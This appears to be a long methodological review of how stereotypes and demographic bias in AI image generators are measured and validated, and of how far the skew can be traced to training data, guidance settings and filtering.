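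A high score isn't always desirable, either. If 0.2% of Iranians wear turbans, an accurate set of 1,000 images would contain about two turbans and vary very little in that respect. A set in which half the people wear turbans would vary far more but be inaccurate.

Dehdashtian and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 tended to have low WALS values for all three nationalities they compared, even where its stereotype scores had improved. They conclude that a model can reduce stereotypes while losing variety, and that researchers should report both scores. In their randomly chosen samples, the Indian faces look very similar, and every Iranian is a man in a turban and religious clothing. These samples are better evidence of the loss of variety than WALS is. A simpler check for repetition is the average distance between pairs of image vectors, calculated separately for men and women.

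### Pooling engineers and nurses

Suppose a generator draws 100 engineers, all men, and 100 nurses, all women. Pooled, the images show 100 men and 100 women, so the distance from equal shares is 0 and the parity score is a perfect 1. Scored separately, each occupation gets a parity score of 0. The pooled score correctly reflects the equal totals but hides an extreme gender stereotype in each occupation.

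Averaging signed scores has the same effect. In the MCAS results for DALL-E 2, the five occupations associated with men average +0.07 and the five associated with women average −0.11. The average for all ten is −0.02, which looks nearly neutral. Mandal and colleagues print the averages for both groups beside the total, so readers can see that the opposite scores largely cancel out.

Scoring each prompt separately and averaging the results avoids this error but hides the direction of the skew. If a generator draws only men for both occupations, the average parity score is still 0. Two averages can distinguish these cases. Both use each prompt's share of men minus the reference share, but one keeps the signs of these gaps and the other drops them. With equal shares as the reference, the male engineers and female nurses average 0 points with signs and 50 without. A generator that draws 75% men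 for every job averages 25 points both ways, which suggests a general default to men.

### How many images are enough

A generator that draws men and women with equal probability will rarely produce exactly equal numbers. For a true share $p$ and $n$ independent images, the usual 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a true share of 50%, the margin is about 22 percentage points with 20 images and about 10 points with 100 images.

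Of the 100 engineers, 16 are women, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 24% for the share of women, using Wilson's method, which suits shares far from one half. The parity score could therefore be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.49, and the excess of men over a 70% male workforce could be from 6 to 20 percentage points. The images are clearly skewed towards men, but a second generator with a parity score of 0.40 might be no better.

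The simple formula fails when every image shows the same group. If all 20 images show men, it gives a margin of error of zero. But a generator that draws women 14% of the time would still produce only men in about 5% of 20-image sets.

Small samples also bias parity scores downward, because chance can lower a balanced generator's score but can't raise it above 1. With six images, a balanced generator produces three men and three women 31% of the time, for a score of 1. It produces a four-to-two split 47% of the time, for a score of 0.67, and a five-to-one split 19% of the time, for a score of 0.33. In the remaining 3% of cases, all six people have the same gender and the score is 0. The average is 0.69. Scoring more prompts makes this average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 1.

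The table uses sample sizes from five projects to show how much the number of images matters. One is the method in the supplement to *FairGen* (2025), which generated 100 images for each of 100 occupations.

| Images per prompt or group | Used by | 95% margin at a true share of 50%, in points | Average parity score of a balanced generator, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Chen and colleagues | about 40 | 0.69 |
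| 12 | Fu and colleagues | 28 | 0.77 |
| 20 | Mandal and colleagues | 22 | 0.82 |
| 100 | *FairGen* | 10 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | Dehdashtian and colleagues | 2 | 0.98 |

The last column applies only if researchers score each prompt separately. Chen and colleagues don't state whether they did this or pooled all the images. They say they follow Fu and colleagues, who generated 12 images per prompt, stitched them together and scored them. This suggests one score per prompt.

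Chen and colleagues' results also make it almost certain that they scored each prompt separately. Before any correction, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had a gender parity score of 0.113 in their test. If that were a pooled score, one gender would make up less than 6% of all the people in the images for 100 occupations. But the test is based on Fu and colleagues' list of occupations, which includes jobs that generators associate with women, such as nurse and librarian. Gupta and Brown used the same model and classifier on other occupations and found 30% women, which would give a pooled score of 0.60.

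FAIRFLOW's gender score of about 0.60 is better than it looks, since a generator that chose each person's gender by a fair coin toss would average only 0.69. A generator that deliberately drew three men and three women for every prompt would get a parity score of 1, although a user who asked for a single image would notice no difference between the two. The coin-tossing generator would score 0.77 in Fu and colleagues' test, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

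More groups make the problem worse. Fu and colleagues use five racial and ethnic groups. With six images, the most even split possible is two people from one group and one from each of the others, which scores 0.83. A generator that drew all five groups with equal probability would score 0.59 on average.

Repeating the whole test with new seeds shows how much the final score varies by chance. Fu and colleagues did this ten times and concluded that the advantage of their method, FairImagen, was much larger than the random variation. This holds against the unmodified model, which scored 0.167 for gender compared with FairImagen's 0.56, but not against the closest rival, a method that swaps gendered words, which scored 0.547. The standard deviations across seeds were about 0.024 and 0.016, so a gap of 0.013 could easily be due to chance.

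The result depends on the choice of prompts, and generating more images with new seeds doesn't measure how much. Ten thousand images of 100 occupations give a precise average for those 100, but another list might give a different one. To estimate this uncertainty, a researcher can draw 100 occupations at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculate the average, and do this a few thousand times. The spread of the averages gives an interval for occupations in general, if the original list was a fair sample of them.

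### Scores to report together

For each prompt, researchers should publish the number of images with each label, including "unclear", and the signed gap from a declared reference, with an interval. For the engineers, they would report 84 men and 16 women, and a gap of +14 percentage points from a workforce that is 70% male, with an interval of 6 to 20 points. If the classifier's error rates are known, researchers should correct the counts before computing the score and include the uncertainty in those rates in the interval.

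The average signed gap and the average absolute gap summarise many prompts more informatively than a single parity score. In small samples, chance raises the absolute gap and lowers the parity score, so a paper that uses either measure should give the number of images per prompt and the value a balanced generator would get with that number. A measure of variety within each group should accompany these figures, because none of them would show that all 16 women had the same face.

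Association scores are most useful as a supplement, for subjects such as a dollhouse or a lathe, where there may be no face to label. Their parts should be reported separately. The counts matter most because anyone who disagrees with the reference or the formula can use them to calculate a different score without generating new images.

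## Checking that the score measures what it claims to

A score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. A gender parity score for images of engineers might barely change over 10,000 images, yet mostly reflect a classifier's tendency to label people in hard hats as men. Social scientists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

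*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to computing. It distinguishes a construct, an abstract concept that can't be observed directly, from its operationalisation, the procedure used to measure it. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. For images, the construct might be a generator's stereotyping of engineers, and the operationalisation might be the number of men a classifier counts in the generated images.

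*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to generative AI. It separates the broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments (such as classifiers and formulas) and the resulting measurements. Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often choose instruments without first defining the concept explicitly. When two audits then disagree, readers can't tell whether the researchers defined stereotypes differently or measured them differently.

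Both papers describe several kinds of evidence, which the table applies to a score for gender stereotypes.

| Test | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the same generator get the same score again? |
| Face validity | Does the score look plausible beside the images? |
| Content validity | Does it cover the whole concept and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other validated measures? |
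| Discriminant validity | Is it independent of things it shouldn't measure, such as image quality? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes, such as changes in viewers' beliefs? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already have good reason to believe about stereotypes? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people start using the score? |

A score's validity is a matter of degree, and researchers have to check it again when they use the score for a new purpose or population.

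### What the score covers

Wallach and colleagues criticise StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for defining stereotypes too loosely. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Dai and colleagues built IMPLICIT-Bench from these two collections, so it has some of the same ambiguity.

The word "bias" can also mean something unrelated to people. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) generated 300 images per model, three for each of 100 random objects. Its measures cover errors such as drawing an apple tree with no apples for "a picture of an apple". These measures are a reasonable way to compare models, but a good score is not evidence that a model avoids stereotypes.

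### Whether the result survives a change of detail

Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year, so the measure was probably capturing something else. Researchers can easily run the same test on an open image generator by repeating the audit with new seeds.

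Averages over large prompt sets tend to be stable. Luo and colleagues found that using one image per prompt instead of eight changed their scores by only about 1%. Results for individual prompts are less stable. IMPLICIT-Bench kept only scenes that leaned towards the stereotype on three seeds, according to at least one of two judging models. When Dai and colleagues tried three new seeds on 300 of these scenes, 61% leaned that way again, compared with 9% of 300 rejected scenes. The selection clearly found real defaults, but three images aren't enough to establish the default for any one scene.

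Small gaps between generators can also be due to chance. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 5, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 3.15 in one run and 3.22 in another with different seeds. Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, so which of the two looks more stereotypical depends on the run. GPT Image 2's average of 3.49 is more clearly different from both.

Changing the prompt template from naming a job to describing the role shifted Midjourney's share of men by more than the whole gap between the four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested. A ranking of generators can stay the same if a new template shifts them all by a similar amount, so researchers should rank them separately for each template to check whether the order holds. *ContextBias* (2026) has a suitable design, which keeps the role in the prompt fixed and changes the context. Its automatic labels agreed well with those of three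 annotators (kappa = 0.82) on 1,200 images from four generators.

When Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 judged Qwen-Image's pictures, they gave different figures for how often the pictures were stereotypical but ranked the types of bias similarly. The ranking is therefore easier to trust than either model's figure.

Dai and colleagues got an improvement from naming the stereotype to avoid, but it held up less well. Qwen3-VL had both rewritten the prompts and judged the images, so the team rescored 297 scenes with InternVL3-8B, which had not rewritten any prompts. The images still looked less stereotypical on average, but none of the methods given the specific stereotype significantly improved the combined score for low bias and fidelity. This makes the original result less certain but doesn't refute it, because a real gain is harder to detect in a smaller sample.

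*EquiSteer* (2026) describes a practical way to check for this problem. Two people labelled 600 images without knowing which came from the modified generator. The researchers used these labels to validate GPT-4o, then used GPT-4o to compare classifiers and recomputed the bias score with each classifier. A change of formula needs the same check, because the distance and parity scores can rank two generators in opposite orders.

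### When measures agree

*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) argues that measures of the same bias should correlate at least weakly, and that if they don't, they are measuring different things. *TIBET* (2023) scores bias by comparing the images for a prompt with those for altered versions of the prompt, and it tested this score against human judgment. Participants saw ten images per prompt and rated the bias from 1 to 5. The correlation between their ratings and the score was 0.51, so the score partly matches human judgment but would still rank many prompts differently.

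High agreement doesn't prove validity either. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with unvalidated ones can give false reassurance. Two programs that use arrests to measure crime will tend to agree, but both will be wrong about crimes that lead to no arrest.

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of the values that generated images convey, found that agreement among AI models can be misleading. People and three AI models judged which image in each of 60 pairs showed a value more strongly. The models agreed with each other more than people did (a kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.30), but their majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.15 with the human majority. People judged the two images to be about the same in half of the pairs, while the models did so in only 5. The study therefore scores only whether a value is present, a task on which its method reaches a kappa of 0.65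 with human reviewers.

The evidence from IMPLICIT-Bench is more encouraging. Two models rated how stereotypical each image was, and their ratings had correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 with human ratings. However, the sample included images from prompts that explicitly requested the stereotype or its opposite. Telling these apart is easier than judging how stereotypical an image from a neutral prompt is, so the correlation for neutral prompts alone could be lower.

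Face classifiers need the same caution. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* found almost perfect agreement among FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace, with an alpha of 0.94 for both race and gender. But the prompts specified the race and gender of every face, and the classifiers may agree less on ambiguous faces from neutral prompts.

A score can also respond to something it isn't meant to measure. CLIPScore is supposed to measure only whether an image matches the prompt, but Roy and colleagues found that it also gives typical images higher scores, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

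### Whether people see the same stereotypes

*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares a stereotype score with users' reactions. The researchers generated 1,200 images with DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core, using 100 prompts about nationalities, occupations and adjectives such as "beautiful". GPT-4o answered between 9 and 12 yes-or-no questions about the images, such as whether they reinforced a negative stereotype about clothing. The score, called the Social Stereotype Index, is the share of "yes" answers.

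GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes. The index fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for nationalities, from 0.35 to 0.11 for occupations and from 0.37 to 0.18 for adjectives. Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's answers for 90 sets of images and agreed with about 88% of the answers. But the research team had written the questions, so this agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the questions as intended, not whether they capture what other people mean by a stereotype.

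The index gives every question equal weight, so it can fall sharply while an important stereotype remains. The rewritten prompts for a dietitian still produced only women, and those for a furious person still produced only men. The rewrites also added details, such as turning "a Bangladeshi person" into a confident, smartly dressed person in a city. The second score therefore no longer measures what the generator does with the original prompt.

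Barve and colleagues also interviewed 17 people in the United States, who each compared the original and rewritten images for nine prompts. Although rewriting had cut the index by more than half, participants preferred the rewritten images only slightly more often than the originals (47% of comparisons against 43%), and were undecided in the rest.

This doesn't show that the index is wrong, because people can notice a stereotype and still prefer the image. Some participants said they wanted diversity but found the stereotypical images closer to what they expected. A more direct way to test the index would be to ask participants which set of images was more stereotypical.

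The interviews also provide little evidence of how the people depicted would judge the images. One participant, unsure what Bangladeshis look like, pictured Indian friends instead. In *SeeGULL*, people inside and outside a region sometimes recognised different stereotypes, so a score that matches outsiders' ratings could miss what members of the group object to. Testing this requires enough raters from each group to measure how much they disagree with one another.

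### Effects on viewers

Several experiments have tested whether skewed images change what people believe. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four with US participants. Each participant saw six generated images and then estimated a percentage, such as the share of US accountants who are men. The images were either uniform (six male accountants, for example) or mixed. A separate group of 135 people answered each question without seeing any images.

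The mixed images moved participants' estimates away from the stereotype in all four experiments. The uniform images moved estimates towards the stereotype in the three experiments about men in certain occupations, beards among Middle Eastern men, and headcovers among Middle Eastern women. They had no significant effect in the fourth, which was about the share of white people in certain occupations. Telling participants that an artist, rather than AI, had made the images made no detectable difference.

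These experiments are good evidence of an immediate effect, but they don't show whether it would last. Participants gave their estimates right after describing the people in six images, so their answers may partly reflect what was fresh in their minds.

Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked a less direct question in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their 100 participants repeatedly saw photos of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They initially chose the white man 32% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. Some participants then saw Stable Diffusion's images of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, while others saw abstract patterns. Only those who saw the generated images became significantly more likely to choose white men. The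 comparison doesn't show whether equally skewed ordinary photos would have had the same effect.

Repeated exposure may matter more than a few images. In another of their experiments, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time on their own and 56.3% while working with a program biased towards that answer. By the last round, the figure was 61.4%. The program gave judgments instead of pictures, so this is only indirect evidence about image generators.

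*Online images amplify gender bias* measured implicit associations in 423 people. After extended exposure to online images, participants associated men with science and women with liberal arts more strongly than a control group, by 0.11 on the test's scale. They differed from people exposed to text by only 0.05, which was not statistically significant, so the evidence that images have a stronger effect than text is weak.

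Images can also affect viewers in ways that counting men and women would not measure. Alvero and colleagues found that seeing AI-generated faces led people to rate the same real job candidates lower. Retouched photos had no such effect. The share of candidates whom participants advanced to an interview changed by less than one percentage point.

Some studies find a change in beliefs, but the image search errors that Wang, Bai and colleagues tested had almost no such effect. Together, the experiments make short-term effects likely for some beliefs, but they provide little evidence about how large the effects are in everyday use.

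None of them tests whether a generator with a worse score does more harm. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 38 ways researchers have measured gender bias in generated images. Twenty-eight begin by predicting the gender of the people shown, and only one tests the effect on viewers' implicit associations. Researchers could test predictive validity by randomly assigning people to view images from generators with different scores, and measuring their beliefs before viewing, immediately after and several weeks later.

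### A standard benchmark or a measure for each use

Luna and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on how people will use the generator. They consider five kinds of harm: who is missing, which stereotypes appear, whether the images demean people, whether the generator follows prompts equally well for men and women, and whether the images influence decisions or beliefs about who belongs in a role. They then match the measures to three of the risk levels in the EU's AI Act:

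- **High risk, such as police sketches of suspects.** Auditors should combine gender counts, association tests and measures of practical failures, such as ignoring a request for a female suspect. They should also vary the seeds and prompts and document known classifier errors.
- **Limited risk, such as images for public health campaigns.** Auditors should start with gender counts against a stated reference, then add association tests and check for problems such as sexualised images.
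- **Minimal risk, such as classroom illustrations.** A simple gender count may be enough, with stricter tests if the use changes.

The auditor records these choices on a card that states the use, the suspected harms and the reasons for each measure. This makes an audit easier to criticise, because a reader can see which harms it left out. But Luna and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with working auditors. The legal risk level may also be a poor guide to some harms. A classroom illustration counts as minimal risk, but many children may see it while they are forming ideas about who can be a doctor.

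Combining several measures also helps less if they share a component. All three association methods in the catalogue use CLIP, as do seven of the 28 methods based on predicting gender. An auditor who combined them could mistake agreement caused by CLIP's own associations for independent confirmation.

Standard benchmarks, by contrast, make it easier to compare models. Luo and colleagues could compare eight because each received the same prompts and labels. A fixed test also lets researchers track new versions and makes it harder for a company to choose whichever measure makes its generator look best.

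A fixed test may not suit a particular use. The source collections for IMPLICIT-Bench mostly record US stereotypes, so a Korean textbook publisher would learn little from the test about the images its books need. Developers can also improve results on familiar prompts without fixing the problem on others. For example, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 looked balanced until an automated search tried other prompts.

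Wallach and colleagues propose standardising the measurement process, so that every audit states its definition, instruments and evidence of validity. That would make audits easier to compare but wouldn't put their results on one scale, so a shared benchmark is still better for ranking generators or tracking versions. Prompts and raters from the intended setting are more informative for deciding whether to use a generator in, for example, a textbook or a police station. An organisation that has the resources for both should run a small shared test alongside its own.

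### Checks for anyone reading an audit

1. Find the definition of a stereotype and the reference distribution. If the audit only measures distance from equal shares, treat the result as a measure of bias.
2. Look at a random sample of the images and see whether the score seems plausible.
3. Look for labelling error rates measured on images from the same generators.
4. Check whether the ranking holds for each template, with a second classifier and with a second formula. Ignore gaps no larger than the difference between two runs with new seeds.
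5. Look for agreement with people, including members of the groups depicted. Agreement between AI models is not a substitute.
6. If the audit reports an improvement, check whether the people in the images changed or only their surroundings, and whether the model that judged the images also helped to produce them.
7. Compare the prompts with the intended use, including its language and country.
8. Treat any claim about harm to viewers as a hypothesis unless the researchers tested viewers.

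## Tracing the skew to the training data

A generator that draws mostly male engineers may be copying the skew in its training images. To check this, a researcher needs those images, a way to find the ones that match the prompt, and gender labels assigned the same way to the training and generated images. Early versions of Stable Diffusion made this possible because they were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of captioned web images.

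### Which training images to compare

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, searched the English captions in LAION-5B for 62 occupations and took a random 500 images for each. They then had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images per occupation for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used CLIP to label gender in both sets. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

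$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

A positive value means that the generated images are further from an even split than the training images.

In their engineer example, women make up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones. Those shares are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so the amplification is $40-25=15$ points. But the training images have two kinds of caption. Where the caption mentions the person's gender, 40% of the engineers are women, and where it doesn't, 10% are. The prompt doesn't mention gender, so the second group is the better comparison, and against it the amplification is $40-40=0$.

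The two groups differ because people tend to mention gender in a caption when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If 1,000 training images of mechanics included 100 women, dropping every image whose caption mentions gender would leave 32 women and 630 men. The share of women would fall from 10% to just under 5%.

Captions also differ from prompts in other ways. A caption with the word "president" may describe the head of a local business association, while Stable Diffusion generates heads of state for the prompt "a photo of the face of a president". Seshadri and colleagues therefore also used only the 500 captions per occupation closest in wording to the prompt. The table shows the amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percentage points.

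| Training images used | "A photo of the face of ..." | "A portrait photo of ..." | Average of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 6.49 | 13.58 | 8.66 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 1.11 | 8.72 | 4.35 |

Better matching removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The remainder is too small to distinguish from zero for the prompt "the face of", but is almost nine points for "a portrait photo of".

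In a final test, the team used the training captions themselves as prompts, and the average amplification fell to 0.68 points. That average somewhat understates the problem, because many of the captions state the gender and the model nearly always followed them. For captions that didn't specify gender, the amplification was 2.05 points.

The averages leave out occupations whose majority switched between the training images and the generated ones. If women were 60% of the people in an occupation's training images and 20% in the generated ones, the averages would exclude it. The 4.35 points therefore measure how far the model exaggerated existing majorities, and might not reflect a general shift towards men.

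Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, so these numbers can't be used to judge current generators. The study's lasting contribution to method was to show that a count of all training images for an occupation can be the wrong baseline. This finding also affects how developers might correct a skew. Adding photos captioned "female mechanic" would make the training set more balanced, but it might do little for the prompt "a mechanic", since the model could learn to draw women mainly when the prompt asks for them.

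### Counting the people in LAION-400M

Seshadri and colleagues examined a sample of images for each of 62 occupations. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the whole of LAION-400M, a smaller collection of the same kind. A detection program drew 276,824,258 boxes around people. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which were too small for reliable gender labels, and kept about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

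Three multimodal models then sorted a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The team trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and ran the classifier on the full set. They labelled race and ethnicity in a similar way, starting from images whose captions contained words linked to each of seven groups. The comparison with human raters showed that these labels are less reliable than the gender labels.

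Men accounted for 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. More than half of the boxes had no clear racial label. White people accounted for about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The captions also contained associations that a model could learn as stereotypes. In images whose captions included crime words such as "thief" or "suspect", the share of men was 57% higher than in the data set as a whole, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher. The shares of white and East Asian people were each 22% lower.

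The team then tested whether the gender balance in the data predicts the balance in a model's output. They used the roughly 2,600 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they calculated the share of women among images that showed only women or only men. They also generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 images per word that each showed one person of recognisable gender.

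For the larger of their two word lists, the correlation between the two shares was 0.80 for both versions. A straight line through the points gave an $R^2$ of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, where

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the share of women the model drew for word $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the share the line predicts from the data, and $\bar y$ is the average over all words. For CLIP, the team measured how much closer each word's vector was to images of women than to images of men. In the CLIP model they describe in most detail, $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the test images. Overall, they report that a linear fit predicts 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

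The fit shows that the data predict which words lead to more women than others, but not that 60% to 70% of the bias comes from the data. If a generator drew 20 percentage points fewer women than the data contained for every word, a straight line would fit perfectly and $R^2$ would be 1, even though the 20-point shift came from somewhere else. $R^2$ would also be 1 for a generator that doubled every departure from an even split, so it doesn't measure amplification.

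The results show signs of both kinds of distortion. Many words that appear mostly with women in the training data still produced images of mostly men, the kind of case Seshadri and colleagues excluded. The points also seem to follow an S-shaped curve, with Stable Diffusion pushing moderate majorities towards the extremes.

### What the fit leaves unexplained

When Girrbach and colleagues replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve, $R^2$ rose by only one to three points, so the shape of the line explains little of the remaining third. They think indirect associations are a more promising explanation. A word that seldom appears beside women could still acquire a feminine association if it often appears with other words that accompany women. The training procedure might also add some of the skew.

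Some of the gap could also come from the comparison. The audit counted every caption with the word "mechanic", including those that say "female mechanic", so the comparison has the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found. The two versions of Stable Diffusion were also trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the team expected to resemble LAION-400M.

The fit is weaker for narrower sets of words. For 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation between the data and CLIP was positive but low. Results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. The 60% to 70% figure therefore applies to gender across a broad range of social roles, and there is no comparable figure for race.

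Even a perfect fit wouldn't prove that LAION caused the skew. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder learned from a separate collection of web images, which probably links nurses with women too. If the generator had acquired the association entirely from the text encoder, its images would still correlate with LAION. Shared labelling errors could also raise the correlation slightly, because one of the multimodal models that helped label the training images also labelled the generated ones. Separating these explanations requires changing the training data and retraining the model with everything else kept the same.

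### Retraining on altered data

OpenAI ran such an experiment before releasing DALL-E 2, as *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains. The company trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings. It trained the first on the original data and the second on the same data without the images that its filters had flagged as violent or sexual. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version generated more men than women, and the second generated almost only men.

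The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters themselves may have been biased.

To correct this, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and gave each image the weight

$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{image})}$$

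An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of four. The weighting gives more influence to the kinds of images that the filters had made rarer. After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had seen a bias.

The skew grew when OpenAI filtered the data and shrank when it reweighted them, which is better evidence of cause than any correlation. The main weakness is that OpenAI gives no counts for the CEO images. The size of the effect is also puzzling. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 48% of their combined uses afterward. Either the filters removed far more images of women from the data relevant to CEOs, or the model amplified a small change.

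In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger set of experiments, training more than 150 CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs each. For some models, they balanced the numbers of men and women in the training data and removed the correlation between gender and occupation. Balancing reduced both the models' general tendency to favor "man" over "woman" and their associations between gender and jobs, but eliminated neither.

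One possible reason is that a model can learn associations indirectly, through objects. It may link pilots with men even if the data show equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere. When the team also balanced gender against a list of such objects, the general preference for men shrank further in some models. But the associations with occupations got worse, probably because the program couldn't satisfy all the constraints at once.

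The order of training mattered too. When only the last tenth of training used balanced data, the general preference still changed sharply, but associations with occupations changed gradually, in line with the total time spent on balanced data. If image generators behave the same way, a short round of extra training on balanced pictures could fix a general default to men but leave many occupational stereotypes in place.

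### Balanced data, unbalanced images

Other experiments began with balanced images and still produced a skew. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, trained a diffusion model from scratch on images of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. They chose prompt vectors that placed "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Most of the nurses the model generated were women and most of the philosophers were men, while its images of people in general were about evenly split. Because the training images were balanced, they can't explain the direction of this skew.

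A skew can also appear without any prompt. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) trained a face generator on a balanced selection from FairFace and reports that it produced a higher percentage of men than the training set contained. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) found the opposite with other balanced subsets of FairFace, where the models produced too many women and the excess grew with the size of the training set. With balanced subsets of another collection of faces, the output stayed closer to the data. These results are hard to reconcile with diffusion models having a built-in bias toward one gender, and they suggest that details of the data or training matter. Labelling errors may account for part of the difference.

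The size of the network may also matter. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), some seeds that led a shallow model to draw someone from a minority in the data, such as a blond man, led a deeper model to draw someone from the majority.

Future training sets will contain many generated images, which could create a feedback loop. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced between 20% and 100% of the real pictures in a set of 2.8 million with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained an open version of CLIP on each mixture and ran similar tests with captioning models. Some biases increased and others decreased. They suggest that the real pictures may already have had similar biases, and that blurry generated faces may have taught the models less about demographic features. They didn't train new image generators,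 so the experiment doesn't show whether generators would become more skewed by learning from each other's pictures.

### Amplification after training

A finished model can also produce different amounts of skew depending on its settings. One of these is the strength of classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making images follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the prompt $y$ and another with no prompt, $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

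$$\tilde s=s(x;y)+w\,\bigl[s(x;y)-s(x;\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the direction in which the network would change the noisy image $x$, and $w$ is the guidance scale. If engineers in the training data are male more often than other people are, a larger $w$ can exaggerate that difference, along with features such as helmets and blueprints.

A simplified calculation shows how much guidance could amplify a skew. Suppose men are 75% of the engineers in the training data but 55% of all the people in it. In the idealized case, guidance with $w=1$ multiplies each group's share among engineers by the ratio of that share to its overall share. Men would get a weight of $0.75\times0.75/0.55\approx1.02$ and women $0.25\times0.25/0.45\approx0.14$. Men would then be $1.02/(1.02+0.14)\approx88\%$ of the engineers the generator draws, even though it had correctly learned that they are 75% in the training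 data. Real generators follow this rule only approximately.

*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva et al., 2025) tested how guidance and the number of sampling steps affect bias in small models trained on data with known associations. The data included digits on matching coloured backgrounds and faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. At low guidance and with few steps, the images followed the association less often than the training data did, while at high guidance the same trained model produced images that followed it more often.

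The number of steps also affected the results in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. The share of women was therefore about four times as high at one end of the range as at the other. Roos and colleagues didn't say whether either figure showed amplification of the skew in the training data, because the difference between captions and prompts made the baseline too complicated to estimate. An amplification figure should therefore be reported with the sampling settings as well as the choice of training captions. The effect of guidance is also a reason not to blame the data every time a generator's output is more extreme than expected.

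### Internet users as a stand-in for training images

Dehdashtian and colleagues suggested that nationalities with fewer internet users are stereotyped more, but they proposed this link to the training data without counting any training images. Their comparison of three countries is weak evidence, because the countries would fall in the predicted order one time in six by chance.

The number of internet users is also a poor measure of how often a country's people appear in training images. Girrbach and colleagues found that captions in LAION-400M mentioned China more than any other country, but only 23% of the images with those captions showed a person. The United States came third in mentions but first in images with people. Neither count shows what the people looked like, and a country could have many pictures online that all repeat the same stereotype.

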